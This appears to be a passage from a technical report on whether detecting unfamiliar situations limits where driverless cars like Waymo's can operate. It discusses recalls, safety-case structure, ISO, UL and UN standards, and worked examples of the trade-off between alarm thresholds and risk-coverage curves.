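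The freeway suspension is the best evidence so far of a limit on how widely driverless cars can operate. In January 2026 freeways were part of Waymo's design domain, and by late November they were not, although the cars could still steer, brake and keep their lanes at speed. For California to lift its ban, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). By this report's definition, that ability is the binding constraint on this part of the domain, since improving it alone should allow the service to return. The "and/or" in the June filing leaves unclear how much of the missing ability is recognition and how much is planning.

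The flood recall also limited the domain, but the car had detected the hazard in that case, so a narrower domain is not in itself evidence of poor detection. A serious fault doesn't always lead to a narrower domain, either. Waymo's published remedy for school buses was software alone, although the company could have kept its cars off certain streets when the buses run. That would presumably have lost it many weekday rides in residential areas. Giving up freeways makes many trips slower, but most can still be made on city streets. The limits on where the cars drive thus reflect how much service Waymo can give up, as well as what its cars do badly.

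This account rests mainly on Waymo's own descriptions, and the company has reasons to present each fault as narrow, rare and already under control. It described the tow truck case as "exceptionally rare" and the closed lanes as "unusual circumstances", and the second description is hard to reconcile with 11 incidents in six weeks. Its statement that the car detected the floodwater is easier to believe, because driving knowingly into a flood sounds no better than failing to see it. The school-bus query may produce a fuller account than any of the filings, because NHTSA has set out to determine what caused the incidents after the remedy and will need Waymo to give an explanation rather than leave a box blank.

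## Safety-case arguments for and against detection as the limit

Before launching in a new city, a company has to decide whether its car is safe enough, and in many countries a regulator has to agree. The car has no crash record there yet, so the decision depends on a safety case. If nobody could complete a safety case without a reliable detector, detection would limit what companies can claim about their cars' safety, even if those cars later had few crashes.

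### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car stops for school buses". Evidence is a test result, a driving record or an analysis. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it can fail even when all the evidence is sound. Two million miles without an injury in Phoenix are good evidence about Phoenix, but using them to support a launch in Denver also requires a reason to think that snow makes little difference.

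Engineers break the main claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. They continue down to single learned components, according to Hodge and colleagues, so that a pedestrian detector gets its own requirements, based on how it might contribute to an accident. An invented outline for the claim "the car is acceptably safe in this city" might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Typical evidence | Where detection enters |
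|---|---|---|
| The car handles the hazards its developers listed | Simulation, track tests, supervised drives | Only as ordinary recognition of known objects |
| It recognises when it has left its design domain | Tests of maps, clocks, rain sensors and weather feeds | Directly, for conditions that no simple sensor measures |
| It copes with unfamiliar events inside the domain | Staged anomalies, recorded surprises, detector scores | Directly, unless the car is safe without noticing them |
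| When it cannot go on, it stops safely | Fallback tests on each type of road | As the trigger, and as a cause of needless stops |
| It injures people less often than human drivers do | Crash records, which before launch come from other cities | Nowhere; the record already includes whatever the car missed |
| All of this stays true after launch | Monitoring of the fleet | In the search for surprises and gradual changes |

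"Acceptably safe" needs a definition too. Engineers from eleven companies, including BMW, Intel and Baidu, aimed for a "positive risk balance" compared with average human driving (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, *Safety First for Automated Driving*, 2019). The draft United Nations rules set a higher standard, at least that of a competent and careful human driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

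Much of the disagreement about detection is about how these smaller claims combine. Weak evidence about unfamiliar events leaves a gap in the safety case if all the claims must hold, but that gap matters much less if a low injury rate is enough by itself.

### What the standards require

ISO 26262, an older standard for electronic faults in cars from the international standards body ISO, fits learned models badly. *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023) reports that for the most demanding class of hazard, about two thirds of the standard's software techniques either don't apply to machine learning or need adapting. In fault injection, for example, engineers corrupt a value to see whether the program still works correctly, but they learn almost nothing from corrupting one of a neural network's several million weights.

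ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken and the design simply isn't good enough for the situation. Engineers sort situations into four areas:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A car ahead brakes, and tests show that the automated car copes | Cones close a freeway lane, and cars have driven through them |
| Unknown | Nobody has thought of a canoe on the road, but the car would brake for it anyway | A truck tows a pickup at an angle, and no car has yet hit one |

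Engineers work to shrink both hazardous areas. They use tests and redesign to make known hazards safe, and road driving and simulation to help find unknown ones. The standard requires them to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, but not to find every hazard.

A novelty detector is meant to catch unknown hazards, but it also flags unknown situations that are safe. It helps little with known hazards, such as the roadworks and school buses in Waymo's recalls.

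UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that Koopman took a leading part in writing, covers what happens when a safety case turns out to be wrong. The company ties each claim to measurements with set limits and keeps checking them after launch. Suppose a safety case assumes that the cars fail to recognise at most one lane closure in 10,000. If the fleet passes 20,000 closures and reviewers find 15 failures, the assumption is false and the company has to revise the case, even if nobody has been hurt.

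Reviewing recordings from the whole fleet is also a form of detection, but people can do it over days or weeks. It can't protect the first car that meets a new hazard, though it may protect later ones. It also depends on a company keeping the staff who review the recordings, and their jobs are easy to cut to save money when nothing seems to be going wrong.

ISO/PAS 8800 (a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard) was published in December 2024 and applies similar thinking to machine learning in road vehicles. It covers a learned component's safety requirements, data, testing, safety argument and monitoring in use. Before it was published, Henriksson complained that ISO 21448 and the planned specification did not explain how to evaluate safety measures for deep learning. ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 do not set a minimum share of anomalies that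 a detector must catch.

### The United Nations rules

The United Nations now has two sets of rules for automated driving systems in general, beyond the Level 3 systems covered by Regulation No. 157. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules, lists them as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Under Regulation No. 185, an approval authority reviews the manufacturer's safety case. Under the global technical regulation, a designated assessor can review it instead, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

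The UN's vehicle forum approved the rules in June 2026 (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026)), but Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December. Its contracting parties have six months from the United Nations (2026) notice of July 30 to object. Unless more than a fifth do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. The United States is still working out its own position. NHTSA (2026) asked in January for public comments on the draft technical regulation and how it might relate to future American action.

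According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that both drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-fail tests. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the manufacturer must show that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. European Union rules for fully automated vehicles likewise require documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk "in the relevant scenarios".

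These rules therefore allow a car without a novelty detector if the manufacturer can persuade the assessor that it is safe. They give less guidance on hazards that nobody listed. According to Inside Global Tech, regulators will audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover "reasonably foreseeable conditions". A canoe on a motorway is perhaps not foreseeable in the way that debris clearly is, but a manufacturer could cover both by listing "large object of any kind".

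On October 2, the European Commission proposed an amendment requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Such a plan might have helped during the San Francisco power cut, when the cars had detected the unlit traffic signals.

### Arguments that detection is the limit

One argument starts from the fact that every safety claim holds only inside the design domain. A car that leaves its domain without noticing has no safety case for what it does next. How much this matters depends on how often it happens. Suppose the car has 0.7 injury crashes per million miles inside its domain and the regulator accepts 3.8. If it drives a share $\varepsilon$ of its miles outside the domain without noticing, with a crash rate $r$ there, the overall rate is

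$$(1-\varepsilon)\times 0.7 + \varepsilon\, r$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1%, the rate outside could be as high as 3,100 crashes per million miles, or one every 320 miles, before the total rate exceeded 3.8. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the limit would be about one crash every 3,200 miles. The car doesn't have to detect every exit, but the company needs a credible estimate of $\varepsilon$, and the car's own alarms can't provide one.

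A company can draw its domain's boundary where it can measure it and suspend service before a storm, but this doesn't show which situations inside the domain are missing from the training data. The argument therefore supports the claim that detection limits what a company can demonstrate. It also gives some support to the claim that detection limits how wide the domain can be, mainly for conditions that are hard to measure, such as patchy snow or standing water. It doesn't show that driverless operation is impossible, because a company can choose a small domain with boundaries it can check.

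Engineers already use detectors during development to look for such gaps. When they find an area that the training data cover poorly, they currently change the requirements or shrink the design domain, according to Hodge and colleagues. Unfamiliar inputs can therefore directly narrow the domain, but in this case the detector has found the gap, and the domain shrinks because the car performs badly there. A better detector might find more gaps during development and shrink the domain further. In a moving car it could have the opposite effect, because a company might keep a poorly covered area in the domain if the car reliably recognised it and slowed down.

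Another argument is that a Level 4 car's fallback, a safe stop, happens only if something triggers it. Wood and colleagues list 13 capabilities that automated cars need, including determining whether the car still performs as specified and limiting what it does when its performance falls short.

But a trigger does not have to measure novelty. Software can check whether the lidar's range has dropped, whether the planned path keeps changing, or whether the car has stood still for a minute. This argument therefore shows that a driverless car needs some kind of monitor, but not that it needs a reliable detector of the unfamiliar. Such checks are weakest when the software makes a mistake with high confidence. If it classifies floodwater as wet tarmac, it may plan a smooth path into the water, and the surface's unfamiliar appearance could then be the only warning.

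The most far-reaching argument is that testing can't uncover every unknown hazard, as Koopman's heavy-tail example suggests. This argument depends on the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in familiar situations, such as a distant shape that could be a bin or a child, and developers can estimate it from data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned, and developers lack the data needed to measure it. A detector of unfamiliar inputs has to estimate epistemic uncertainty, but nobody can guarantee that a network's features, even those of a large pretrained vision model, will distinguish unforeseen objects from familiar ones.

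Prediction has the same difficulty. A car may recognise a kangaroo, or a person on a new kind of electric scooter, but still predict poorly where either will go next.

If a proof of safety on open roads required a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty, no such proof would be possible. Developers can prove safety only under stated assumptions and then try to reduce the number of assumptions they need. But if driverless cars had to wait for perfect detection, none could ever qualify, and both ISO 21448 and the United Nations rules require acceptable remaining risk rather than proof. The argument therefore does not show that driverless cars must wait for better detectors. It does support the narrower claim that the evidence for how a car handles unknown hazards will always be weaker than the evidence for known ones.

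### Arguments that it is not

The simplest objection is that a car can act safely without recognising anything as unusual. Hodge and colleagues accept that an unfamiliar input is not necessarily unsafe, and criticise researchers who confuse the two. Their example is a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings. Its networks may become very uncertain under a black ceiling, although the ceiling's colour is irrelevant to avoiding collisions. An ideal detector would ignore such differences, so it would have to distinguish them from differences that matter for the task.

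A car that brakes for anything solid avoids much of the problem of detecting novelty, though this doesn't help with water, closed lanes or a police officer's signals. This objection refutes the claim that driverless operation is impossible without detecting novelty, because it describes another way to operate. It does less to weaken the claim that detection limits how wide the operating domain can be, since braking works best on slow streets. The company must also still show that a few general responses cover the surprises in its domain.

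Another objection is that companies can measure the risk of the whole car instead of proving that each part works. Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) describes a safety case that covers hazards from the car's architecture, its behaviour on the road and the operation of the service. Waymo's *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025) sets out criteria for approving a software release, including its predicted collision risk. A missed anomaly affects this prediction only through the harm it may cause.

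For common harms, measurements can accumulate quickly. At Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, the rule of three gives

$$\frac{2.996}{3.77\times 10^{-6}} \approx 795{,}000\ \text{miles}$$

without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that the car does no worse than people. A hundred cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover this in 80 days. A car with Waymo's average rate of 0.67 would have a 59% chance of getting through without such a crash, and a single crash would raise the requirement only to about 1.26 million miles.

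Somebody still has to authorise the first 795,000 miles, using evidence from other cities or from drives with a person ready to take over. Measuring deaths would take far longer, and the other weaknesses of crash records remain. Measuring the safety of the whole car answers the claim about safety arguments for ordinary injuries, but not for rare and severe failures common to a fleet. It also counts strongly against the claim that driverless cars cannot operate without reliable detection, since regulators and companies can accept a measured risk whatever its causes.

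Companies can also replace detection with a narrower operating domain, better maps or remote help, which is another reason to reject the claim that driverless operation is impossible without reliable detection. But rules that confine a system to its domain also limit where it is useful, as Hodge and colleagues note. Maps also go out of date, and remote staff can advise only when the car requests help.

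This objection doesn't refute the claim about width, which predicts that a company will give up roads its car can't judge. But a company may also give up roads when its car has detected the hazard, as Waymo's flood recall showed.

Something other than detection may limit driverless cars first. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* lists safety concerns, development costs and differing national rules as factors slowing their adoption. Mercedes gave up its Level 3 system because of demand and cost, and simulated cars given perfect information about the scene still failed a tenth of their routes. Each case that a perfect detector would not have changed weakens the claim that detection limits how widely driverless cars can operate.

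These obstacles partly overlap with detection, though. Companies spend part of their development budget finding rare events and fixing how the car responds to them, and regulators may hesitate because they can't tell how a car will handle such events. A company could therefore report cost as its problem when poor detection is part of what makes the car expensive. The main limit may also differ between city streets and freeways, or change as the technology improves.

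The new rules offer a partial test of whether regulation is the constraint. If differing national rules hold driverless cars back, services should spread faster in countries that apply Regulation No. 185 than in similar countries that don't. The comparison would be rough, because countries also need traffic laws that allow a car without a driver. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

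### What a lower alarm threshold costs

A company that decides to rely on a detector has to choose its threshold. A lower threshold catches more anomalies but stops the car more often, and a stopped car can cause a crash. Let $\lambda$ be the number of dangerous anomalies per million miles, $R$ the share that the detector catches, and $F$ the number of false alarms per million miles. If $h_m$ is the chance of an injury crash after a missed anomaly and $h_s$ the chance after a stop, the expected number of injury crashes per million miles is

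$$H = \lambda(1-R)\,h_m + (F + \lambda R)\,h_s$$

This assumes that the car stops at every alarm and that stopping always prevents the crash with the anomaly itself. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 100 and $h_m$ is 2%. A stop leads to an injury once in 10,000 times on a city street and once in 1,000 times on a fast road. All the numbers are invented:

| Threshold | Anomalies caught | False alarms per million miles | Crashes per million miles, city street | Crashes per million miles, fast road |
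|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0% | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| High | 50% | 100 | 1.02 | 1.15 |
| Medium | 80% | 1,000 | 0.51 | 1.48 |
| Low | 95% | 10,000 | 1.11 | 10.20 |

On the city street, the medium threshold is best. Lowering it further catches 15 more anomalies per million miles, which prevents 0.3 crashes, but the 9,015 extra stops cause 0.9. On the fast road, even the medium threshold is too low, and the best threshold misses half of the anomalies. With the low threshold, the car would be about five times as dangerous there as with no detector.

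If the car slowed down instead of stopping, and this cut the risk on the city street to one injury per 100,000 responses, the low threshold would become the best choice, with about 0.2 crashes per million miles. This optimistically assumes that slowing down prevents as many crashes as stopping. Even so, a company may gain more by making the response to alarms safer than by improving the detector.

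Needless stops are also a regulatory matter, because guidance for the United Nations regulation deals with unreasonable disruption to traffic (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). A manufacturer therefore could not defend every needless stop as caution. Hodge and colleagues add that avoiding missed anomalies generally matters more than achieving a high overall ranking score, but that too many false alarms make a system slow and lead its operators to distrust it. The detector's alarms may then have little effect, even if its recall is high.

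### The risk-coverage curve

Engineers can show part of this trade-off as a curve. Coverage is the share of inputs that the detector accepts as familiar enough for the car to use. Risk is the error rate among those accepted inputs. If input $i$ has novelty score $s_i$ and error $\ell_i$, the values at threshold $\tau$ are

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i: s_i \le \tau\}}{n}, \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i\le\tau} \ell_i}{\#\{i: s_i \le \tau\}}$$

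In a hypothetical example, ten camera frames are ranked from most familiar to strangest, and the perception network makes serious errors on the sixth, ninth and tenth.

| Frames accepted | Coverage | Errors among them | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 16.7% |
| 8 | 80% | 1 | 12.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 2 | 22.2% |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

If the safety requirement allows a risk of 15%, the car can use eight of the ten frames. If it allows no errors, the car can use only five, though it could use seven if the detector ranked all three errors last. With random scores, the risk would average about 30% at any coverage. The curve therefore measures how well the novelty score identifies the network's errors, which is more relevant to the car's safety than how well the score identifies unusual images.

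In his thesis, Henriksson uses such curves to connect a learned model's performance to safety requirements. A safety engineer sets the maximum risk, reads off the coverage and decides whether the car can still do its job. This is more useful than an AUROC because it leads to a decision. However, the coverage depends heavily on the test images. When Henriksson and his colleagues moved their networks from Cityscapes to American streets, coverage fell so far that a safety case for an American city based on the Cityscapes curve would be badly wrong.

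The curve also leaves rejected frames out of the risk, but in traffic those frames lead to slowing, stopping or a request for help, each with a risk of its own. A company therefore needs an estimate like $H$ as well as the curve. It must also know whether the rejected frames come singly, in which case the car can use the frames before and after, or in one long block.

### A safety argument for the detector itself

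Once a safety case relies on a detector, the detector's failures become hazards. Hodge and colleagues recommend replacing phrases such as "a robust detector" with a measurable requirement that specifies a false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. For a moving car, the requirement would also need a time limit. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer consider the longest time it could take.

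The detector must also work when the perception network fails, and a good average score doesn't establish that it will. Suppose perception misses one dangerous unfamiliar object in 1,000, and the detector misses 10% of unfamiliar objects overall. If the two fail independently, both miss one object in 10,000. If they use the same features, the detector might miss 90% of the objects that perception misses, so both would miss nine in 10,000. The detector's average score would be almost the same in both cases.

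Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors built into the perception model, which they call filters, from separate ones around it, which they call wrappers. A filter is more efficient, but its performance is closely tied to that of the model it checks. A wrapper can be more independent, but being a separate program doesn't guarantee this, since the wrapper and the perception model may have been trained on the same images of dry streets.

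Measuring the joint failures directly takes a great deal of data. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses no more than 10% of the objects that perception misses, a company would need about 30 objects that perception missed and the detector caught, with no misses by the detector. If perception misses one dangerous unfamiliar object in 1,000, finding 30 takes about 30,000 encounters with such objects. If a car meets one every 10,000 miles, the fleet has to drive 300 million miles, more than Waymo's whole driverless record to June 2026. Staged objects and simulation would be much faster, but as with the benchmarks, their objects may not represent those on the road.

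Developers can write such an argument for a small system. Henriksson, Borg and other colleagues worked on SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system with a complete published safety case that includes an outlier detector. SMIRK is a driver-assistance function with one main task, and its developers made its dataset in a simulator. A driverless taxi has many more tasks and no driver to correct a mistake. Each time its developers retrain the perception network, the network's features may change, and the developers have to check again that the detector catches what the new network misses.
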